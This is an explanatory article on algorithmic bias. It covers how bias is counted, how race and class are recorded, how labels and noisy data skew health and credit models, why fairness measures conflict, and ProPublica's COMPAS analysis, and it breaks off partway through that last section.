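# Algorithmic bias in images, text and location data: how it is measured, how it shapes decisions about race and class, and how it is reduced

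## What algorithmic bias is and how it is counted

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats or misjudges groups of people, such as groups that differ in race, sex, age, disability or class (social and economic position). Banks, employers, courts, hospitals and welfare offices use computer predictions to help make decisions about people, and a bias in the prediction can carry over into the decision. Bias also occurs in systems that do not themselves make decisions, such as those that tag photographs, transcribe speech or write text.

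Research on the problem predates modern artificial intelligence. Since the 1960s, psychometricians, who specialise in educational and mental testing, have studied how fairly test scores predict performance at school or work (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*). The problem drew wider attention in the 2010s, when machine learning spread into high-stakes decisions. *Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) singles out a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which reported racial bias in COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

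The word "bias" has several meanings. Statisticians use it for any systematic error, without implying prejudice. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an introductory textbook chapter, uses the example of a poll of Twitter users, which gives a biased picture of the whole population because its respondents are rarely a random sample. ISO/IEC's standards document *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) treats some bias as necessary to a system's purpose and calls the rest "unwanted bias". In popular usage, Mitchell and colleagues write, a biased model is one whose predictive performance differs *unjustifiably* between social groups. Ahmad and colleagues call a system biased if at least one widely accepted fairness measure shows any difference between groups, justified or not. That rule is easy to apply, but hardly any working system would pass it. It is more informative to state which difference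 a test found and how large it was.

### From labelled examples to a decision

Most of these systems contain a model, a formula whose numbers a computer has set by working through examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs facts about a person or item, called features, with a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict. A bank might supply the income and credit history of 100,000 past borrowers, each labeled as having repaid or not. The computer adjusts the formula until its outputs fit the labels closely, and the bank then applies it to new applicants. The label may differ from what the users care about. Courts want to predict crime, for instance, but the usual label is a new arrest.

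A model's output is normally a score, such as a risk of default or the similarity of two faces. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the ideal score as r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x for whom the outcome Y is true. A real model can only approximate this share, because no dataset contains enough people with every combination of features.

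To turn the score into a decision, someone picks a threshold and acts on every case above it. The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a wrongful flag does harm c₁ and a missed case does harm c₂, flagging a person with score r has an expected harm of (1 − r)c₁, and leaving the person alone has an expected harm of r·c₂. Flagging does less expected harm whenever r exceeds c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If both mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is one half. If a wrongful flag is three times as harmful as a missed case, the threshold rises to three quarters. The people who run the system set these values, so two agencies with the same model can reasonably flag different people.

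A score can be wrong for a group even if it does not use machine learning or mention the group. The body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so a person who weighs 68 kg and is 1.76 m tall scores about 22. A doctor might treat everyone who scores above 30 as at risk of diabetes, but the index tends to overstate the risk for taller people because of how the formula scales with height.

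Leaving race or class out of a model's features seldom keeps the information out, because other features carry it. These features, such as a postcode, a surname or a dialect, are called proxies. Each proxy is often weak, but a model can combine many of them. Suppose two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent features. Using one feature, a model can identify a person's group correctly 54% of the time. Combining a hundred such features raises the accuracy to 84%, and combining four hundred raises it to 98%. Real features carry overlapping information, so accuracy rises more slowly in practice, but a browsing history or a long application form contains many of them. Amazon found this problem in 2015 in an experimental model for screening job applications. The model had no field for gender, yet it gave lower scores to applications that contained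 the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

### Counting errors in two groups

Suppose a system scores 1,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B, and 500 people in A and 200 in B actually have the outcome it predicts. The system flags 400 people in A, 300 of them correctly, and 160 people in B, 120 of them correctly. The remaining counts can be found by subtraction, and the rates by dividing one count by another.

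| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Outcome true | 500 | 200 |
| Outcome not true | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged rightly | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| True cases missed | 200 | 80 |
| Rightly left alone | 400 | 760 |
| **Base rate** | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| **False positive rate** | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| **False negative rate** | 200 of 500 = 40% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
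| **Precision** | 300 of 400 = 75% | 120 of 160 = 75% |
| **Share flagged** | 400 of 1,000 = 40% | 160 of 1,000 = 16% |

The base rate is the share of a group for whom the outcome is true, and it does not depend on the system. The false positive rate is the share the system flags among people for whom the outcome is false, and the false negative rate is the share it misses among people for whom the outcome is true. Precision is the share of flagged people for whom the outcome is true.

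The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong. In group B, the system wrongly flags 40 people. The false positive rate is 5%, because 40 is 5% of the 800 people for whom the outcome is not true. The share of flags that are wrong is 25%, because the system flagged 160 people in total.

Which gap people notice depends on their role. An official who handles only the flagged cases finds that three in four are correct in each group, and may conclude that the system works equally well for both. But someone in group A for whom the outcome is not true is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a similar person in group B. Both calculations are correct. When base rates differ, an imperfect system cannot make all of these measures equal at once.

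Overall accuracy, which vendors like to quote, helps little here. The system is right about 700 people in A and 880 in B, so it appears far better for group B. But a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 800 people in B, because the outcome is rare there.

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, so it depends on what a flag leads to. If a flag brings extra medical care, the selection rates are 40% in group A and 16% in group B. If it brings a fraud investigation, the favourable decision is not being flagged, and the same counts give rates of 60% in A and 84% in B, which puts group A behind.

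Filling in the table also requires knowing the outcome for all 2,000 people, and often some outcomes are unknown. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

### Three things called bias

Such a table directly shows two of the things people call bias, but not a third. For *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on harm from algorithms and found fairly settled names for all three.

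A system causes "quality-of-service harms" when it makes more errors for some groups than for others. For example, a 2020 study of commercial speech recognition in five US metropolitan areas, cited by Ahmad and colleagues, found about twice as many wrong words in transcripts of speakers who identify as Black as in those of white speakers.

Unequal outcomes, or "allocative harms", are differences in who gets a job, flat, loan or benefit. Shelby and colleagues cite housing advertisements targeted by race, which leave some people with fewer homes to choose from, and screening tools for child maltreatment, which can amplify existing bias against poor parents. Outcomes can be unequal even when a system makes no errors. A flawless system would flag exactly the true cases in the table, which are 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on why the base rates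 differ and how being flagged affects people.

Demeaning or stereotyped output is called a "representational harm", and it can occur without a decision about any particular person. Researchers have found that a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women, and that advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often beside searches for first names common among Black Americans. This kind of bias is the hardest to count because there is usually no label that gives the correct answer. The definitions have also been loose, and in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) try to tighten them by separating what a text does from the effect it has in the world. On their account, a stereotyping text presents the members of a group as alike, as different from others, and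 as authentic members because of the trait in question. A demeaning text sets a group apart and diminishes it without that claim about authenticity. An erasing text ignores differences that matter, for instance by denying that a group exists. Under this definition a stereotype can be flattering, as in the "model minority" myth, and a test that searches only for hostile language would miss flattering stereotypes.

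The boundaries between these categories are not firm. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a paper on image tagging, argues that computer vision systems mostly cause representational harm because organisations do not typically use them to hand out opportunities or resources. That is reasonable for photo tags but much less so for police searches for a suspect's face. For language models, *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) says that researchers rarely measure the real-world disparities that generated text produces, and recommends tests of unequal performance partly because they are easier to build. A performance gap on a benchmark is therefore evidence of a possible unequal outcome, but someone still has to check whether that outcome occurs.

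### Recording race

The table puts everyone in group A or group B, so when the groups are races, someone has to decide which one each person belongs to. Race is a social category that history, law and custom have shaped and continue to change. Before 1960, US census interviewers judged people's race; since then, the Census Bureau has asked people to state their own. A federal directive in 1977 set out five racial and ethnic groups. A revision in 1997 allowed people to choose more than one race, and another in 2024 added a Middle Eastern and North African category, as Grossi (2026) recounts in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*.

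"Race" in a dataset can mean different things. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish the race a person ticks on a form, the race an observer assigns, the race a person believes others see, and physical appearance, such as skin tone. They recommend choosing among these based on the research question. Self-description suits statistics on disease and death. An observer's judgement may suit a study of discrimination better, because people who discriminate act on what they perceive. If an organisation has neither, analysts may infer race from a name, address or photograph, which adds errors.

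The choice matters much more for some groups than for others. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that observers in a large US health survey agreed with 98% of people who called themselves white and 96% of those who called themselves Black, but with only 35% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander participants. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compared old and new records at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and found that staff had recorded as white 58% of the patients who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native, and 47% of those who described themselves as Asian or Pacific Islander. An audit that relied on the staff's records would count most of the American Indian or Alaska Native patients as white. They would make up only about 0.3% of that group, so even severe mistreatment of them would barely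 change its average.

Datasets often have poor documentation of how race was recorded. For its COMPAS investigation, ProPublica took racial categories from a Florida sheriff's office, and one of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified defendants. A person's recorded race can also change. Research cited by Hanna and colleagues found that even how people describe their own race is affected by their arrest record and class position. These difficulties are a reason to state how a dataset records race, but not to stop comparing racial groups, since people and institutions still treat others according to race, however imprecise the category is. Ahmad and colleagues also warn against applying US results to other countries, where accent, dialect or income may matter more.

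### Measuring class

Class poses a different difficulty because it has several reasonable measures and most datasets contain none of them. *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024) describes the usual ones. Researchers can ask about education, income and occupation, or show people a ladder and ask which rung they stand on. The two methods can give different results, so the American Psychological Association recommends using both. That takes at least four questions, some of them intrusive, whereas race or gender usually takes one. The Great British Class Survey also covered savings, social circles and cultural tastes. Its researchers used more than 160,000 responses to derive seven classes, ranging from an "elite" to a "precariat".

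Work on bias has mostly ignored class. Cercas Curry and colleagues searched the main archive of research on language technology and found only 20 papers that dealt with class even in part. One measured class by restaurant prices, and several used averages for a whole county or country, so a poor household in a rich county was counted as rich. The neglect is odd, because research on social differences in speech began with class. In the early 1960s the linguist William Labov asked clerks in New York department stores where to find goods that were on the fourth floor, and noted whether they pronounced the "r" in "fourth floor". Clerks in the more expensive stores dropped it less often. Such differences in speech can serve as a proxy for class in any system that processes language.

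The wider field has a similar gap, with articles at the main fairness conferences mentioning race and gender about ten times as often as socioeconomic status, according to *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024). The field's favourite dataset, Adult, adds to the gap because income is the outcome that models have to predict from it. In April 2026, *SocioEval* (2026) still described systematic tests of how class affects models' decisions as scarce. The law probably contributes, since the US protected classes that Hanna and colleagues list include race, religion, sex, age and disability, but no measure of class. *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act* (2025) counts ten EU countries that do name something close to class, such as social origin, social status or property.

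Race and class overlap, and a postcode carries information about both, so a gap between neighbourhoods does not by itself show whether race or class explains it. Comparing people by race alone can hide how poor white people are treated, because they are averaged with better-off white people. A comparison by income alone can hide worse treatment of Black people at every income. Harm may also be specific to a combination of traits. Mitchell and colleagues recall US lawsuits in which Black women could not prove sex discrimination, because white women had not suffered it, or race discrimination, because Black men had not.

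Grossi cites a public health example from Paul Starr, coeditor of *The American Prospect*. Death rates rose among white American adults without a college education, and Starr says that without data on race, many people would have assumed the rise was mostly among minorities. He was writing against two US proposals of 2026. One, published on 10 September, would bar questions on race from the 2030 census and later ones. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advanced the other in July by two votes to one, and it would end employers' reports on the race and sex of about 50 million workers. The American Community Survey, which is smaller and more frequent than the census, would still ask about race, but statisticians use the census as the benchmark for such samples.

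## How data, labels and features carry bias into a model

The phrase "biased data" covers several different faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds photographs of women until they make up half the set, and the detector improves for women. Her colleague trains a model on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, and it rates few women as suitable. He adds more women too, but the model still rates few of them as suitable because the new records contain the same kind of biased rating.

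Suresh and Guttag trace harm to six sources, several of which can affect the same system: unequal past conditions, unrepresentative samples, mismeasured features or labels, one model for groups that differ, unsuitable test data, and misuse of the finished model. They also write the process as a chain of functions. A function s picks people from the population, and two others, r and t, turn those people's true features and outcomes into the values recorded in the dataset. Collecting more data changes only s. If r or t is faulty, as with the job ratings, the new records pass through the same faulty step.

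### Unequal conditions and unrepresentative samples

A model can reproduce inequality even from accurate data. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that matched reality would have shown few women. Suresh and Guttag call this historical bias. They argue that the people a system affects should help judge whether such a result is harmful, and note that Google changed its results to show more women.

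The same problem arises in lending, as Kusner and Loftus discuss in a 2020 article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader. If employers discriminate against disabled people, some of them will have less money and find it harder to repay a loan. The lender's records of missed payments may be accurate, but a model fitted to them will carry the effects of the employers' discrimination into decisions on new loan applications.

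A sample can also bias a model by leaving some people out. Data from smartphone apps under-represent poorer and older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. About 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a dataset used to train many image-recognition models, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite a study in which a model trained on ImageNet did worse on several categories, such as "bridegroom", when the pictures came from countries like Pakistan or India.

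Health records also leave some people out. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) simulates this by varying who appears in the records by race, income, education, employment, housing and insurance, among other traits. The poor patients who do appear may be unusual, for instance because they came in only once they were very ill. If so, counting each of them twice would not make the data represent the poor people who stayed away.

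Even a proportional sample can contain too few people from a small group for a reliable estimate. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a sample of 10,000 will include about 500 of its members. An average for those 500 is more than four times as uncertain as an average for the other 9,500, assuming that people vary equally within both groups. Collecting more data from the small group reduces this uncertainty.

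### Mismeasured features and labels

Many features and labels stand in for something harder to observe, and they cause bias when they measure it differently for different groups. If a factory watches some workers more closely than others, it will record more of those workers' mistakes, and the record may then seem to justify watching them even more closely. Police records can produce the same feedback loop. Doctors more often miss or misdiagnose women's conditions when self-reported pain is a symptom, so a label based on diagnosis understates how many women have the condition.

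Features can mislead in a similar way. In one study, colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury helped predict strokes. According to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, these features have no real relevance to strokes and only indicate that a patient uses a lot of health care. A model that relies on them may work less well for people who seldom see a doctor.

Poverty is one reason people see doctors less often. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models predicted deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks less well for people of lower socioeconomic status. These gaps could come from missing patients, poor measurements or illnesses that are harder to predict, and the performance figures alone do not show which.

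### A health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A commercial healthcare algorithm shows how much the label matters. US health systems use it to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, which outside researchers rarely get. The hospital they studied automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

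The researchers compared 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black with 43,539 who described themselves as white, using records from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Clinical measurements also showed higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia in Black patients than in white patients with the same score.

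The algorithm's label was total medical spending in the coming year, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar spending. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

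Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, such as transport, job demands and childcare, and to others that involve race more directly, such as distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. It remains unclear how much of the spending gap comes from class and how much from race.

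The researchers simulated how patients would be selected without the gap. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was predicting, which no model can know in advance, so a working system would probably achieve less. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three models that differed only in the label they predicted, and none used race. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

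| Label | Their share of all spending | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected group also accounted for more of the illness, though less of the spending. Even the illness label may understate need, because patients who seldom see a doctor can have undiagnosed conditions.

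The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the patients, features and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

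Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked people at random within each band of scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

### Why deleting race does not remove it

The health algorithm used past costs, diagnoses, procedures and medications as features, but not race. These features reflected much of the racial difference in spending. If they had contained information only about illness, equally ill patients would have received equal scores.

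A formula in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows how a biased label and revealing features work together. Its example concerns gender. Suppose assessors rate men b points too high and women b points too low, and a model learns to predict those ratings as well as the features allow. A tester then changes only the signs of gender in each application and compares the scores. The average gap between the male and female versions is

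gap = (gap the model would have with accurate labels) + 2b × (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the applicant is a man, judging by the features of the male and female versions.

If b is half a point, the biased ratings add 0.8 of a point to the gap when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, but only 0.1 when they are 55% and 45%. Deleting the gender column makes no difference if the rest of the application predicts gender just as accurately. The same arithmetic applies to race.

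If two groups differ on average in the true outcome, a model that can infer a person's group may use it to predict that person's outcome, even when all the labels are accurate. Two otherwise identical applications can then receive different scores because one contains a sign of the applicant's race.

An organisation that deletes every feature carrying racial information might have little data left. Kusner and Loftus give the example of a parole algorithm that omits ethnicity but keeps the number of previous offences. Past policing and plea bargaining can affect that number, and most other data about defendants have similar problems, so the developer must discard nearly everything or keep biased data. A model can detect a patient's race even from medical scans.

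### One model for groups that differ, and tests that miss the problem

Leaving out race can also make a model less accurate if the same measurement means different things in different groups. Suresh and Guttag call this aggregation bias. Their example is HbA1c, which doctors measure in the blood to diagnose and monitor diabetes. Studies suggest that HbA1c levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women, so a single model may not predict complications well for any group, even with plenty of data on each.

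Adding race does not always improve a formula, however. One formula for estimating kidney function included a race adjustment that implied Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* warns that this could restrict Black patients' access to care, including kidney transplants. Whether race belongs in a formula depends on what it would correct and how good the evidence is for that correction.

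Testing can miss such faults because the test data may have the same gaps as the training data. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two sets of photographs that researchers used to test face analysis. If a system failed on a third of the dark-skinned women in the second set, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.5 percentage points.

The measure used to evaluate a model can also hide a fault. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used health algorithms, including the one in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, by how accurately they predicted cost. An algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs could do well on that test. Even a sound test is valid only if people use the model for its intended purpose. Courts sometimes use scores built to predict future crime to help decide sentence length, which is a different task.

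### Thin files and noisy credit scores

The health algorithm consistently scored Black patients too low for their level of illness, which is a systematic error. Random noise makes some scores too high and others too low, so a group's average can be right even when many individual scores are wrong.

Suresh and Guttag suggest that purely random errors matter less, because a model with enough data will still arrive at the right formula. That can be true of random errors in a numerical label, which average out, but random errors in a feature weaken its measured link with the outcome however much data there is. Even a correct formula cannot give a precise score to someone the lender knows little about.

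Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem in US mortgage lending, using the credit files of 50 million people. To find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, they checked whether those people fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards or car loans, in the two years after applying.

Blattner and Nelson then measured how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked people by risk. Their main measure was the probability that the score rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, which is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for a perfect ranking. This probability was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. They inferred race from names and addresses, pooled all minorities into one group and used a credit bureau's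 estimates of income, so these figures are averages over imprecise categories.

A separate model of lending decisions estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. A hypothetical example shows how this difference affects approvals. Two groups have the same true creditworthiness, averaging 600 points with a standard deviation of 50, and the lender approves anyone whose creditworthiness it estimates at 640 or more. The noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 25 points in group A and 55 in group B.

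Under the assumptions of Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender's best estimate is a weighted average of the applicant's own score and the group's average. A noisier score gets less weight. The score's weight is 50²/(50² + 25²) = 0.80 in group A and 50²/(50² + 55²) = 0.45 in group B. For someone who scores 660, the lender's estimate is therefore 648 in group A and 627 in group B, so it approves one applicant and refuses the other. Overall, it approves about 19% of group A but only 12% of group B. The lender can do this without knowing anyone's race, because it can see how little information an applicant's file contains.

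Noise can also increase approvals. If the threshold were below the average, the same calculation would pull weak applicants up towards that average, and the lender would approve more people in group B. But in either case, the lender would be worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

About half of the gap in accuracy came from differences in people's credit files. Scores ranked people with ten to fourteen accounts much better (0.85) than people with one or two (0.72), and minorities were about twice as likely to have so few. Scores were also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted before, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have done so.

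The rest of the gap was mainly among people with no record of default. Adding data on payday loans, which do not appear in ordinary credit files, did not narrow it. Blattner and Nelson think less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict for poorer and minority borrowers, though their evidence is only suggestive.

They also tested whether the way companies build credit scores was at fault. Using 219 facts from each credit file, they trained their own models on about 365,000 mortgage applicants. Neither fitting a separate model to each group nor reweighting the data to give the groups equal influence made much difference. The models for different groups used similar facts in similar ways. The main problem in this market was therefore that lenders had too little information about each borrower, rather than aggregation bias or a shortage of minority borrowers in the training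 data. Lenders needed additional information, such as a record of rent payments, which adding more borrowers with equally thin files would not supply.

In their simulations, making scores equally precise for all groups cut the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants went to people whom lenders had been refusing even though a loan would have been worthwhile. These estimates depend on the lending model's assumptions, including that risk and noise follow bell curves. In practice, the problem can also sustain itself, because people who cannot get credit have fewer chances to build the history that would make their scores more precise.

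Noise and tilt call for different remedies, but they can produce the same pattern in the data. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, noise alone made people with the same credit score default at different rates depending on their group, provided that the groups' true risks differed. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in default rates, and many readers took it as a sign of tilt. Adding 20 points to a group's scores corrects them if they are 20 points too low, but if they are merely noisy, the lender approves more people without getting any better at telling who will repay.

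### When better prediction widens a gap

A more accurate model does not necessarily narrow the gap between groups. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning models for predicting default on US mortgages, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning.

For example, suppose an old model gives 1,000 borrowers, 800 white and 200 Black, the same 5% risk of default. A new model correctly separates them into 600 people with a 3% risk and 400 with an 8% risk, so the average is still 5%. If 65% of the white borrowers and 40% of the Black borrowers are in the safer group, the average predicted risk falls to 4.75% for white borrowers and rises to 6% for Black borrowers. The 80 Black borrowers in the safer group benefit, but Black borrowers as a group now look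 riskier.

Fuster and colleagues identify two ways a more flexible model could have such an effect. It might find more complicated relationships between the permitted features and default, or it might combine those features to infer a characteristic the lender has left out, such as race. Deleting proxies would address only the second. Blattner and Nelson's results suggest that deleting them would not achieve much in mortgage lending, because adding race to a model's inputs barely improved its accuracy.

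The two studies are compatible because they examine different kinds of improvement. Blattner and Nelson simulated more precise scores for the groups whose scores were noisiest. Fuster and colleagues studied the change a lender makes when it buys better software but collects no new information about its applicants.

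## Measures of fairness between groups and why they conflict

Whether a lender's new model is fairer than its old one depends partly on the measure of fairness. One measure compares how many applicants in each group get a loan, another how many good borrowers in each group are refused, and a third how often people with the same score default in each group. The new model can be fairer by one measure and less fair by another, and when the groups default at different rates, some conflict between the measures is unavoidable.

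### The main measures

Most of these measures are conditional probabilities. Let G be a person's group, S the score, Y the outcome (1 if true, 0 if not) and D the decision (1 if the system flags the person, 0 if not). P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) is then the share the system flags among people in group A for whom the outcome is not true. A system satisfies a measure if the value is the same in every group. The table gives the values for the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, assuming that a flag leads to a fraud investigation.

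| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(D = 0 ∣ G) | 60% | 84% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | P(D = 1 ∣ Y = 0, G) | 20% | 5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | P(D = 0 ∣ Y = 1, G) | 40% | 40% |
| Precision | P(Y = 1 ∣ D = 1, G) | 75% | 75% |

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, means that groups have equal selection rates. Predictive parity means that they have equal precision. Error rate balance, or equalised odds, means that they have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The example system has equal precision and equal false negative rates, but its selection rates and false positive rates differ between groups.

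Calibration, which applies to scores, requires P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) for every score s, so that a score of 7 means the same risk in both groups. A stricter version also requires the score to be a correct probability, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome.

Calibration resembles equal precision, but neither guarantees the other. Even when scores are calibrated, precision can differ between groups, because it pools everyone above the threshold and one group may have more people far above it. The example shows that precision can also be equal when scores are not calibrated. With "flagged" and "not flagged" as the only two scores, 75% of flagged people in each group have the outcome, but among people who are not flagged, 33% of group A (200 of 600) and 10% of group B (80 of 840) have it.

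### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In the example it is 60% ÷ 84% = 0.71. US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 to judge how employers select staff. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, so the example system fails. Some audits instead report the highest rate minus the lowest, which here is 24 percentage points.

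Neither figure measures whether the decisions are correct. A system that made only correct decisions would have an even lower ratio, 50% ÷ 80% = 0.63. Equal selection rates may be a reasonable aim in hiring or university admissions, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) finds them hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

The ratio can also hide a large gap when the unfavourable decision is rare. If an agency investigates 2% of one group and 1% of another, it leaves alone 98% of the first and 99% of the second. The impact ratio is 0.99, which passes easily, although people in the first group are twice as likely to be investigated.

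### Why unequal base rates force a gap

A short calculation links the false positive rate to the other measures. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The outcome is true for pN of them, and the system correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, where PPV, short for positive predictive value, is another name for precision. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome is not true gives Chouldechova's identity:

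FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

In group A the three factors are 1, 1/3 and 0.6, which multiply to 20%. In group B they are 1/4, 1/3 and 0.6, which multiply to 5%. Only the first factor differs, and it depends on the base rate alone. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system's flags are all correct or all wrong.

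Suppose the agency wants to lower group A's false positive rate to 5%. If it keeps precision at 75%, it can flag only 75 people correctly and 25 wrongly, so it misses 85% of true cases instead of 40%. If it keeps the false negative rate at 40%, it must cut wrong flags from 100 to 25 while still finding 300 true cases. That would raise precision to 92%, which probably requires better information about group A. The agency could also equalise the two groups' false positive rates by wrongly flagging 120 more people in group B, but this would not help anyone in group A.

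A related theorem covers scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group, in the stricter sense.
- People for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups.
- People for whom the outcome is not true have the same average score in both groups.

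They prove that a system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The proof starts from calibration, which makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome in both groups, and y the average score of people with it. If the base rates are 50% in group A and 20% in group B, then group A requires 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and group B requires 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2. These simplify to x + y = 1 and 4x + y = 1, so x must be 0 and y must be 1. Prediction must therefore be perfect, with everyone who has the outcome scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0.

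If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have many solutions. For example, giving everyone the base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions but is useless for telling people apart. Equal base rates make the conditions compatible, but do not ensure that a given system meets them. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can nearly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

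### The COMPAS dispute

These results appeared during an argument about COMPAS, a score made by Northpointe (now equivant) to predict reoffending. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used it in deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from 2013 and 2014 with new arrests within two years. It counted a score of 5 or more on the 10-point scale (medium or high risk) as a flag. The percentages below are calculated from ProPublica's published counts.

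| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

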